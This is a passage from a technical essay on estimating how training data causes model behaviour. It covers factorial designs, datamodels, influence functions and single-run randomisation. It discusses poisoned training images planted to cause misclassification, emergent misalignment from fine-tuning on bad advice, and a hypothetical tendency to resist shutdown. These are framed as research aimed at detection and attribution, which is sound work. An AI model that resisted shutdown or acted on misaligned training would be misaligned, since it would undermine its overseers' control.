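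The repeats therefore make it very likely that *something* produces the 0.0116 nats for the gate and Muon. They can't show that it is the gate and Muon. In every combination that Sengupta ran, the product of the five switches is +1. Multiplying both sides of that equation by $x_Sx_Ex_H$, and using the fact that any switch times itself is 1, gives

$$x_G\,x_M = x_S\,x_E\,x_H$$

The interaction between the gate and Muon (GM) therefore has the same pattern of pluses and minuses as the three-way interaction between normalisation, experts and the hybrid (SEH). The measured value $C_1$ has the expectation

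$$\mathbb{E}[C_1] = \text{GM} + \text{SEH}$$

and this is equally true for two seeds or two thousand. More seeds make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they contain no information about how it divides.

Only different combinations can provide that. In the 16 that Sengupta left out, the product of the switches is −1, so $x_Gx_M = -x_Sx_Ex_H$ and the same calculation would estimate the difference:

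$$\mathbb{E}[C_2] = \text{GM} - \text{SEH}$$

Half the sum of $C_1$ and $C_2$ then estimates GM, and half their difference estimates SEH. The whole effect would be due to the gate and Muon if the missing half also gave 0.0116, and to the other three switches if it gave −0.0116.

Reversing every switch in each of the original 16 runs gives these runs. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) describes this technique, called foldover, as a way to remove bias caused by effects that the first analysis ignored. It works here because five is odd, so reversing all the switches changes the sign of their product. With four switches and a product of +1, reversing them all would reproduce the same half, so the experimenter would have to reverse just one.

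The missing half would double the cost, but part of it may be enough to test the assumption that three-way and larger interactions are negligible. Sengupta's model with every switch off belongs to that half, and its result counts against the assumption. If only main effects and pairwise interactions existed, the effect of the gate in that model would be its average effect minus its four pairwise values. With the figures for the first seed, that is

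$$0.0021 - (0.0108 - 0.0063 - 0.0073 + 0.0042) = 0.0007$$

So the gate should have made almost no difference there, but it lowered the error by 0.019 nats. With a standard deviation of 0.0036 between runs, the gap is nearly four standard errors. Unless that one run's result was due to chance, combinations of three or more switches matter, and we can't safely attribute the 0.0116 to the gate and Muon alone. Sengupta likewise cautions that the experiment doesn't show which other change reduces the gate's benefit.

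The most useful extra run depends on the decision at hand. The model with all five switches on had the lowest error of the 16 with both seeds, so a developer might ask whether it needs the gate. The gate's near-zero average effect doesn't answer this, for the reason Neyman gave in 1935. The direct test is to train the model with only the gate off, a run that is also in the missing half.

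## Randomising which data each model sees

Even a fractional factorial design becomes unmanageable with hundreds of features. Researchers can instead choose at random which parts of the data each model trains on. This works for thousands of parts at once, but it changes the quantity that the experiment estimates.

The two-by-two example of harmful content and advice format shows how. Harmful content added $b_1 = 7$ points to the misalignment rate in code format, and the interaction $b_{12}$ added another 11 in advice format. Suppose the team tosses a weighted coin for each model, so that a share $p$ of the models train on advice whatever their content. The average effect of harmful content is then

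$$(1-p)\,b_1 + p\,(b_1 + b_{12}) = b_1 + p\,b_{12}$$

Harmful content therefore adds 8.1 points on average if one model in ten trains on advice, 12.5 if half do, and 16.9 if nine in ten do. All three figures are correct, because randomising the format gives the average effect over a population of models in which $p$ is the share that train on advice. Holding the format fixed gives the effect in one setting.

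A developer who has settled on a recipe should hold the rest of the data fixed. The average suits a researcher who is studying harmful content in general, or who doesn't know what other data people will combine it with. That researcher still has to choose $p$, preferably to match the datasets people use. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) makes the choice explicit by defining a main effect as an average weighted by how often each combination of the other factors occurs.

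Researchers can easily compute one quantity and report it as the other. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals and found that 19 had left the interactions out of the analysis. This makes real effects easier to detect if the interactions are zero, but leads to wrong inferences about the separate treatments if they are not.

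### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, turned random subsets into a general method. They worked with small image classifiers, which they could train in enormous numbers. From CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labelled training photographs, they drew a random half, trained a model on it from scratch and recorded its output on every test image. They repeated this 300,000 times. For each test image, they then fitted an equation that predicts the output from the list of training images the model had received:

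$$\hat y(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j x_j$$

Here $S$ is the subset, $d$ is the number of training images, and $x_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The weight $\theta_j$ is the estimated effect of including image $j$. Ilyas and colleagues call the fitted equation a datamodel. Their outcome $y$ was the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. The margin contains more information than whether the answer was right.

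An equation with 50,000 weights can easily fit noise. They therefore used LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(\hat y(S_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |\theta_j|$$

The first term is the average squared error over the $m$ trained models, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Using 300,000 models with no penalty gave worse predictions than using 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

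The same pool of models is used for every test image, so studying more behaviours takes little extra computation. Even so, the whole project, which included a set of satellite photographs and several subset sizes, took about four million training runs. This was possible only because each CIFAR-10 model took 17 seconds to train.

To test the datamodels, the team drew new random halves, trained 100 models on each and compared their average margin with the prediction. The correlation was above 0.99. That figure is inflated because it pools many test images, some of which are easy to classify whatever the training data. But the team also found a clear linear relationship within individual images, which is surprising for a process as complicated as training a neural network.

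The datamodels also predicted the results of deliberate deletions. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images, retrained, and found a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual changes on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite photographs. They estimated that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images would each be misclassified, on average, after removing a particular set of at most 250 training images, or 0.5% of the data.

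Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out what the weights mean. If each item enters the training set independently with probability $p$, and $\lambda$ is zero, the best-fitting weight is a simple difference between two averages:

$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[y \mid j \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid j \text{ absent}]$$

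This is a treatment effect averaged over everything else in the data. With only two items, it equals $b_1 + p\,b_{12}$, as in the example of content and format.

Ilyas and colleagues made every subset the same size, which slightly changes the comparison because including one image means leaving out another. The difference is negligible for one photograph among 50,000, but it would matter for a group that made up a tenth of a corpus, as the filler text did in the pretraining experiments.

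To study a training-data feature, researchers would randomise groups of documents that share it. They could sort a corpus into 50 groups, such as stories about hostile machines, stories about helpful machines and news about AI companies, and toss a coin for each group before each training run to decide whether to include it. The equation then has only 50 weights, and each weight estimates the effect of everything the documents in its group have in common, which may be more than the group's label describes.

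### Why the inclusion rate matters

Suppose that two documents are equivalent and that a behaviour appears if a model trains on either of them. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, write this kind of redundancy as

$$y = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

so $b_1 = 1$ and $b_{12} = -1$. The average effect of the first document is therefore $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the second is present. The first document makes a difference only when the second is missing.

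| How often the other document is present | Measured effect of one document |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.1 |
| Always (one document removed from the full data) | 0 |

The documents and the way models learn from them are the same in every row. The zero is the right answer for someone deciding whether to delete one document from a finished corpus, because the behaviour would survive. But deleting both documents removes the behaviour completely, so the zero doesn't show that neither matters. To find out which documents *can* produce the behaviour, a researcher needs runs in which the alternatives are often missing. The inclusion rate therefore affects which question the experiment answers, and a measured effect means little without it.

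With $m$ equivalent documents, the effect of including one is $(1-p)^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the inclusion rate. For ten documents, the effect is 0.39 at a rate of one tenth. At a rate of one half it is 0.002, which is too small to detect in most experiments. Low rates are therefore better for finding large groups of interchangeable documents.

Low inclusion rates are worse for finding documents that work only in combination. If the behaviour requires both documents, then $y = x_1x_2$ and the effect of each document equals the inclusion rate $p$. The effect is therefore 0.5 when half the data is included and 1 in the full data. No single rate is best for both cases.

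Ilyas and colleagues made a similar argument about photographs. A typical picture of a plane against a blue sky resembles so many training images that, in large subsets, no single one affects how models classify it. The classification of an unusual picture may depend on a handful of training images, whose effect is hard to isolate in small subsets because most of the other data is missing too. In one case, a datamodel fitted on 10% subsets identified near-duplicates of a test image that one fitted on 50% subsets missed.

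Web text about misbehaving AI probably resembles the planes. Many thousands of documents tell much the same story, so removing any one would change almost nothing. Tice and colleagues removed nearly all such text at once, and the effect they found could be large even if each document's effect in the full corpus was close to zero.

### Averaging over inclusion rates

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted "poisoned" images in CIFAR-10 to make models misclassify pictures containing a small red square. The poisoned images were so redundant that randomly deleting up to half of the training data did not change the wrong prediction, so each one had almost no effect in the full dataset. The prediction changed only when models trained on somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data.

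Since nobody knows that range in advance, Lin and colleagues average over inclusion rates. They draw a rate $p$ for each model, and then include each item with probability $p$. If $U(S)$ is the measured behaviour after training on subset $S$, the average marginal effect of item $n$ is

$$\mathrm{AME}_n = \mathbb{E}_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{S \mid p}\bigl[\,U(S \cup \{n\}) - U(S)\,\bigr]$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the other items.

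If $p$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value. In game theory, the Shapley value is a player's share of a joint payoff, calculated by averaging what that player adds over every order in which the players could join. The two are equal because a uniform $p$ makes every subset size equally likely, and the Shapley value also gives every subset size equal weight.

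For three equivalent documents, the Shapley value of each is the average of $(1-p)^2$ over inclusion rates $p$ from 0 to 1, which is one third, so together they account for the whole behaviour. At a fixed rate of one half, the effect of each is one quarter, and a quarter of the behaviour goes unassigned. The Shapley value is therefore convenient for sharing out credit or payment, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting one of the three documents from the full corpus, which is zero.

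Varying the inclusion rate $p$ causes a problem for the regression. Models with a higher $p$ have more of the items, so the presence of one item becomes correlated with the presence of all the others. Lin and colleagues therefore code a present item as $1/p$ and an absent one as $-1/(1-p)$, up to a constant. This code averages zero at every rate, which removes the correlation, and the regression weights are then proportional to the average marginal effects.

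LASSO again reduces the number of models needed. If only $k$ of the $N$ items have an effect, that number grows in proportion to $k \log N$ instead of $N$ or more. In an experiment with 50 poisoned images among 50,000, the method used about 12,500 models. Of the images it flagged, 97% were poisoned, but it found only 54% of the poisoned images. In a smaller experiment with ten poisoned images among 4,960, it found all ten with about 1,000 models, and 96% of its flags were correct.

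The team flags an item if its weight exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they give each real item a "knockoff", an imaginary item that has its own coin tosses but never enters any training set. Any weight a knockoff receives must be noise, so the knockoffs show how many false alarms to expect at each possible threshold.

The assumption that few items matter suits planted poison. It is much less plausible for a broad disposition, such as a tendency to resist shutdown, because a great many documents may each contribute slightly to it. In that case $k$ is nearly as large as $N$ and the saving disappears.

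Randomising groups helps here too. Lin and colleagues sorted 300,000 product reviewers into 300 groups and randomised first the groups and then the reviewers within them. With 1,500 models, they identified 60% of the reviewers whose data they had poisoned, with almost no false positives. Without the groups, the method had not yet identified any of them with that many models.

### What a linear equation misses

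A datamodel adds up separate effects, so it can't represent redundancy. For the two equivalent documents at an inclusion rate of one half, the best linear fit is

$$\hat y = 0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

When each document is included in half the models, the best linear fit predicts 0.25 with neither document, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. The true values are 0, 1 and 1, so the fit is a tolerable approximation, and it explains two thirds of the variance between models. When each document is included in nine models out of ten, the best linear fit explains only 18% of the variance. It predicts that removing both documents would lower the behaviour by 0.2, but the behaviour would actually fall from 1 to 0.

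Saunshi and colleagues proved a general version of this. The mean squared error of the best linear fit equals the combined squared size of all the interactions, on a scale that depends on the inclusion rate. With two items it is

$$b_{12}^2\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

They also found a way to estimate this error without fitting a datamodel. The researcher trains models on pairs of random subsets that partly overlap and measures how similar the models' outputs are. If the overlap gives the two subsets a correlation of $\rho$, the effects of single items contribute to the similarity in proportion to $\rho$, interactions between two items in proportion to $\rho^2$, and so on. The way similarity falls as the overlap shrinks therefore shows how much of the variation comes from interactions. The number of runs this takes doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

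Saunshi and colleagues estimated that, for 1,000 test images, a linear fit works well where models are confidently right or confidently wrong, and worse where they are close to undecided. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) gives a small example near a decision boundary where a linear fit fails and a non-linear equation succeeds. This is a problem for research on behaviour, because changes in the data presumably matter most where a model is close to undecided between a harmful action and a safe one.

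The loss in practice varies a great deal. *Aioli* (2024) found that a linear equation was enough to describe the effect of mixing scientific papers, books and question-and-answer pages in different proportions, and any interactions appeared to be small.

Heidari and colleagues built a task at the other extreme, in which models had to combine three relations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. They spread the relations over 24 groups of training data, some redundant and some complementary, and trained models on 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets of these groups. A linear datamodel fitted to the results left 67% of the variance in new subsets unexplained. Adding interactions between pairs of groups reduced this to 35%.

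Their own method reduced it to 7%. One version represents the outcome as a sum of a few products:

$$\hat y = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj}x_j)$$

Each product has one factor for every group, so it can represent interactions among any number of groups without a separate coefficient for each combination. Redundancy between two groups needs only two products, since $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 = 1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)$.

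The advantage was smaller when they fine-tuned a pretrained language model on facts about sport and music. The share of variance explained rose from 58% with the linear equation to 67%, with a standard deviation of 5 to 8 points across data splits. Adding only pairwise interactions didn't help. A researcher with no particular reason to expect redundancy could reasonably start with a linear equation, provided they check it on the kind of deletion they care about.

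### Estimating influence without retraining

Few people can train thousands of language models. *DsDm* (2024), a paper on data selection, notes that regression on retrained models gives the true linear weights if there are enough runs, but that the runs take a lot of compute. Randomising documents within a single run takes much less compute but doesn't suit most behaviours. A team can also use small proxy models, since *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways.

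Another approach is to calculate the effects from gradients, which describe how a small change in each of a model's weights would change some quantity. An influence function estimates how a behaviour $\phi$ would respond if document $n$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_n} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_n$$

Here $w_n$ is the importance of the document, $\nabla\ell_n$ is the gradient of the model's error on it, and $\nabla\phi$ is the gradient of the behaviour. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error. It is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

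The formula also assumes training has reached a minimum of the error. *MAGIC* (2025) avoids both the assumption and the approximation by differentiating through the whole training process, and its predictions are nearly exact by the usual measures. It fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so its predictions apply to one run rather than an average over seeds. It also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the results depends on the training recipe.

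*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that this method is convenient because one gradient yields predictions for every possible subset. The same property makes it unsuitable for redundant data, because each prediction is a sum of separate effects measured at the full dataset. For the two equivalent documents, the derivative of $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ with respect to each is zero when both are present, so the method would predict that deleting both changes nothing.

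Researchers therefore have to check such estimates by retraining. The standard check, the linear datamodeling score, uses random subsets again. The researcher trains models on each subset and calculates the rank correlation between the measured and predicted outcomes. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, compared four methods this way, using 400 retrainings of GPT-2.

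Chance variation between runs lowers the score even for perfect predictions. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this effect for an ordinary correlation, and the version based on ranks behaves almost identically:

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation without noise, $R$ is the number of seeds per subset, and $\lambda$ is now the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ was 3.43 for a typical test image, so a perfect method would score only 0.77 with five seeds and 0.48 with one. For GPT-2, $\lambda$ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score 0.96 with five seeds. Scores from different experiments are therefore not comparable unless they are corrected for noise. Vary and colleagues make this correction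 by estimating the variance from as few as two seeds per subset, and could reproduce five-seed scores with two to five times fewer retrainings.

A high score shows that a method ranks *random* subsets well on average. It doesn't guarantee that the method will accurately predict the effect of removing every document with a particular feature, which leaves a much more unusual subset.

### Influential bad advice

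Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied these estimates to emergent misalignment and checked them by retraining on filtered data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then estimated how much each example had contributed to the misalignment, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each filter.

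Removing a random fifth left the rate almost unchanged. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The estimates therefore help identify which examples matter. WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, was less useful. Removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

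The data was also highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set, which explains why leaving out a random fifth made so little difference.

Paulo and colleagues say their method can't reveal how examples interact, but their results suggest that examples do interact. Training on only the least influential 5% still gave a misalignment rate of about 20%, compared with under 5% for the original model. Yet removing the least influential fifth from the full dataset also made the model worse. If each example had a separate effect that simply added to the others, these two results wouldn't occur together. Perhaps milder advice dilutes the more extreme advice when a model trains on both. Shorter training is an unlikely explanation, because the results hardly changed when the team repeated some of the remaining examples to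 keep the number of training steps the same.

The team also tried to find out what made an example influential by having a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate, and selecting training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by estimated influence. Some other property, or a combination of several, may be responsible. What makes an example influential may also differ between models, since influence estimates from other model families were less effective than OLMo's own for filtering its data.

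Filtering by influence changes every property the influential examples share, so it can't show which property matters. The correlation with overconfidence is a good reason to run a matched experiment, in which one model trains on confidently worded bad advice and another trains on the same advice in hesitant wording. Mixing each version with milder examples in some runs but not others would show whether the effect of confidence depends on the rest of the data.

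## Randomising documents within one training run

Random subsets take hundreds or thousands of training runs. When the outcome belongs to an individual document, such as whether the model remembers it, researchers can instead toss a coin for each document within a single run. If $T$ is the set of included documents and $C$ the set of excluded ones, the estimated effect is the difference between two averages:

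$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i \in T} y_i - \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{i \in C} y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's score on document $i$, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of documents in the two groups.

The excluded documents are necessary because a model can predict some text, such as a stock phrase or a simple sentence, without having memorised it or even seen it. The coin toss makes the included and excluded documents equally easy to predict on average, so any difference in how well the model predicts them should come from training.

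Privacy researchers use this design, with test items they call canaries, to measure how much a model leaks about its training data. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the older method, which randomises one canary at a time and repeats the training thousands of times. In a one-run audit, each of many canaries has a 50% chance of inclusion, and the auditor guesses from the finished model which ones it trained on. A higher share of correct guesses indicates more leakage.

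The estimate is an average over documents, so it doesn't give the effect of any particular one. It also applies to only one trained model. Adding documents makes the average more precise but doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed.

### Texts repeated a random number of times

A coin toss gives only two doses, present or absent. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used more in *Hubble*. They collected book passages, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions, and randomly assigned most of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. To make sure that texts assigned zero copies were absent, they searched the main corpus for documents that matched any of the texts and deleted the 7,540 they found. They then inserted the copies between ordinary documents. These totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller of their two corpora.

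The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, each with and without the insertions. Each run with insertions shows how memorisation varies across the full range of copy counts. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for it to supply a missing personal detail almost every time, if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy on three of the benchmarks rose after a single copy of a question and its answer.

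The model trained on the larger corpus memorised a text less strongly from the same number of copies, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text. Both comparisons required separate runs, because each run has only one corpus size and one model size.

### Ten experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the OLMo 2 family on 210 billion tokens, of which they changed 3.7 billion, or 1.8%. Their model started from the same initial weights as the original and received the rest of the data in the same order, so the original could serve as a control. The run took 15 days on eight H100 chips. They also trained models of three other sizes, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters.

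Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reproduced their qualitative results. One of them measured how much a model's accuracy improves when it sees benchmark questions with their answers during training. Bordt and Pawelczyk kept 10,000 questions out of the data and inserted another 17,000 between 4 and 144 times each. Accuracy was about one percentage point higher on questions repeated four times than on the held-out ones, and 19 points higher on questions repeated 144 times.

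With 8,000 questions repeated four times and accuracy near 55%, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.75 points, so the one-point gap could easily be chance. The 19-point gap is about 17 times its own standard error, even though only 2,000 questions were repeated 144 times.

A related test suggests that the groups were not perfectly balanced. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted another set of questions only early in training and checked how much of the benefit remained at the end. The effect was still significant for the least repeated and the most repeated questions, but not for those in between. More repetition should not lead to a weaker effect, and they suspect that some groups contained easier questions. Subtracting the original model's accuracy on the same questions would remove such differences.

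Other experiments in the run needed that second model from the start. In one, Bordt and Pawelczyk added 500,000 synthetic maths problems, which made up 0.09% of the training data. Accuracy on new one-step problems was 99.6%, against 39.2% for the original model. On ten-step problems it was 9.1% against 4.8%, where guessing would give 4.3%. The original model has to be the control because no part of the new model's mathematical ability was randomly left untreated. But the original model also lacks the other nine treatments, so attributing the gain to the maths problems assumes that those treatments had no effect on maths.

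### Testing whether the experiments affect each other

Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a way to test this assumption before committing to a long training run. They call a set of experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution regardless of which others are in the run. Training every combination of ten experiments in full would take far too much compute, so the test uses short runs from a saved checkpoint.

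They began with the original model at step 100,000 and trained it for another 100 steps, replacing about 1% of the data in those steps with material from experiment $j$. Afterwards they measured the outcomes of all the experiments, including the ones whose data they had not added. They repeated this from the same checkpoint for each experiment in turn. If $Y_i^{\{j\}}$ is the outcome of experiment $i$ after training on the data of experiment $j$, and $Y_i^{\varnothing}$ is the outcome with no experimental data, the results form a table with the entries

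$$D_{ji} = Y_i^{\{j\}} - Y_i^{\varnothing}$$

The diagonal entries, where $i = j$, show the effect of each experiment on its own outcome. The others show side effects and should be close to zero. A final row gives the outcomes after training on the data from all the experiments at once. If the experiments are independent, this row should match the diagonal.

To decide what counted as close to zero, the researchers trained the model on ordinary data for 2,000 steps and measured each outcome every 100 steps. They treated a side effect as real only if it was larger than the difference between that outcome's highest and lowest values in this run.

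To check that the test could detect side effects, the researchers also ran it on ten standard benchmarks, which they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, and many other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other. The researchers found no significant side effects among the experiments. For comparison, training on the maths problems raised accuracy on the simplest maths questions by 45.4 points. The pattern was the same with a much later checkpoint and with models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

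This is good evidence against large side effects. The test could miss smaller ones, since maths scores in the larger models drifted by about a point with no intervention. A hundred steps may also be too few to reveal effects that take a full training run to develop. The higher dose partly makes up for the shorter time, but Bordt and Pawelczyk could not raise it much further because replacing 5% of the data began to harm the model's general performance.

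The test did not suit one of the ten experiments, in which Bordt and Pawelczyk had removed 1,000 passages from the training data to see whether the model could still complete them word for word. It completed 74.4% of them. A checkpoint already trained on those passages can't show what happens when they are missing from the start. Any experiment that removes text has this problem, including one that filters out stories about rogue machines.

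### Comparisons in runs that nobody randomised

Most existing models come from runs in which nobody tossed a coin, but a model still trains on different documents at different times. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this to measure memorisation with a method from economics called difference-in-differences. It compares how much a model improves on a batch of documents after training on it with how much it improves over the same period on validation documents, which it never trains on:

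$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \bigl[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\bigr] - \bigl[\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\bigr]$$

The model trains on the batch at step $g$, and the researchers test the model at a later step $c$. $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-probability that the model gives at step $c$ to the documents in that batch, and $\infty$ marks the validation documents.

Suppose the average for a batch rises from −100 to −94, while the average for the validation documents rises from −104 to −101. The batch improved by 6 and the validation documents by 3, so the estimated effect is 3. Comparing only the final values would give 7, because it would include the 4-point lead the batch had before the model trained on it.

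The method depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that the model would have improved as much on the batch as on the validation documents if it had not trained on the batch. Nobody can observe whether this is true. It is a weaker assumption than supposing that the two groups were equally easy to begin with, which can be false if developers remove duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data. Parallel trends could also fail, for example if one group consists of simple texts from which the model has little left to learn.

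Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public checkpoints. They scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences at 96 points in training. Memorisation was strongest soon after a model trained on a batch, especially while the learning rate was high. It then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing detectable. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was strongest for the most recent batches.

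Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training six further models with the inserted texts confined to part of the run. The finished model had not memorised the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter, but when they appeared only in the last quarter it had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. This agreement makes it more plausible that the trends in the Pythia models were parallel.

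A second method, regression discontinuity, works when a fixed cutoff determines which items receive a treatment. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) applied it to tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens before a model trains on it. A common kind of tokeniser builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of existing tokens into a new one until it reaches a preset size, such as 32,000 tokens. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model receives it as one token; otherwise it might receive "he" followed by "llo".

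Words that make the list are more common than words that don't, so comparing all of the first with all of the second would be misleading. But the candidates ranked just before and just after 32,000 are almost equally common, and only the arbitrary cutoff separates them. Lesci and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

$$y_v = f(k_v) + \tau W_v + \varepsilon_v$$

to candidates near the cutoff. Here $y_v$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the characters of candidate $v$, $k_v$ is its rank, and $W_v$ is 1 if it is in the vocabulary and 0 if not. The function $f$, for which they used a straight line, describes how the score changes gradually with rank, and $\varepsilon_v$ is the remaining error. The effect $\tau$ is the sudden jump at the cutoff. Interpreting the jump as an effect of the vocabulary requires that the scores would otherwise have changed smoothly there.

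In a model with 57 million parameters (not counting its token embeddings), the average log-probability was −7.72 for candidates just inside the vocabulary and an estimated −10.60 for the same candidates without a token of their own. Having its own token therefore made a string about 17 times as probable, a difference of 2.88 nats. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about one nat, or a factor of 2.7. The estimate was unstable when the researchers used fewer than 500 candidates around the cutoff, but stable when they used at least 1,000 on each side.

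Strictly, the result applies only to candidates near the cutoff, although the scores varied so little with rank that the effect may be similar further away. The same method could work for other features of training data. For example, many developers score web pages for quality and keep those above a threshold, so they could compare how well a model predicts pages just above and just below it.

### Interference between documents

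All these comparisons are open to interference, because the treated and untreated documents share one model. König and colleagues regard this as a central threat to single-run studies and note that it has received little discussion. They write the assumption that rules it out as

$$Y_i(a_1, \dots, a_n) = Y_i(a_i)$$

where $a_i$ records whether document $i$ is in the training data. The equation means that the score on a document depends only on its own treatment and not on the treatment of the other $n-1$ documents.

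Suppose a team randomises several thousand similar short stories and tests how often a model can supply their endings. The figures below are invented.

| | None of the other stories included | Half of the other stories included |
|---|---|---|
| This story left out | 10% | 22% |
| This story included | 40% | 42% |
| Effect of including it | 30 points | 20 points |

A single run that assigns each story by coin toss produces only the right-hand column. The team would compare 42% with 22% and report an effect of 20 points, whereas training on one story alone has an effect of 30 points. The estimate is lower because the untreated stories have gained 12 points from the treated ones, while the treated stories have gained only 2. Randomising more stories wouldn't help, because the coin toss has already made the groups comparable, but the control stories no longer show what the model would do without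 the treatment.

The 20-point difference correctly measures what one story adds when half of the others are present, but it doesn't measure the effect of the whole collection. An included story scores 32 points higher than it would if the team had used none of the stories, and the run cannot show this. If interference had raised both groups by the same 12 points, it would have cancelled out of the difference, and the estimate for a single story would have been right, but the team would still have missed the 12 points.

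Interference can also make an effect look too large. Wei and colleagues found that inserting questions from WinoGrande, a test of which noun fits a gap in a sentence, lowered accuracy on WinoGrande questions they had not inserted. This is probably because the questions come in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers, so a model that has memorised the answer to one tends to get the other wrong. Accuracy was lower on the partners of inserted questions than on other unseen questions. The model therefore does worse on the control questions than an uncontaminated model would, which exaggerates the benefit of contamination.

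Wei and colleagues could detect this because they had also trained models without insertions, which fill in the missing left-hand column of the table. Bordt and Pawelczyk's study allows the same check. Their model scored 55.15% on the 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, and the original model scored 55.51%. Interference of that size hardly matters for an effect of 19 points, but it is a sizeable fraction of an effect of one point.

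Both teams also looked for interference between different kinds of text. Wei and colleagues trained three models, giving each only the copyright, privacy or benchmark texts, and found that each behaved like the full model on the kind it received. This check and the dependence test give little evidence about interference between documents of the *same* kind, where we expect it to be strongest.

Privacy auditors have studied the problem most closely. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify interference as one of three reasons why a one-run audit can fall short of the true leakage. Dagréou and colleagues worked out exactly when it disappears in least-squares regression, a much simpler kind of model. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the features of two canaries, adding the first to the training data changes the error on the second by

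$$\Delta \ell_2 = \gamma\, x_1^{\top} K^{-1} x_2$$

The matrix $K$ summarises the features of the rest of the training data, and $\gamma$ is a number that depends on both canaries and the fitted model. The change is zero if $x_1^{\top}K^{-1}x_2 = 0$, which roughly means that the canaries have nothing in common after accounting for how the other data varies. The result doesn't carry over exactly to neural networks, but Dagréou and colleagues used it as a guide. They designed canaries whose internal representations in an image classifier overlapped as little as possible, and their audits detected more leakage than earlier one-run methods did.

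Choosing dissimilar items works for an auditor, who can use any canaries, but it helps little in studying stories about rogue machines, because the similarity between the stories is part of what makes them interesting. It is better to group closely related documents into families and randomise each family as a unit. Near-copies then receive the same treatment, and interference remains only between families.

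The team could also measure interference by including 10% of the documents in some families and 90% in others. If the left-out documents score higher in the 90% families, training on related documents must be raising their scores. This comparison still misses anything that affects every document in the run equally.

### Behaviour of the whole model

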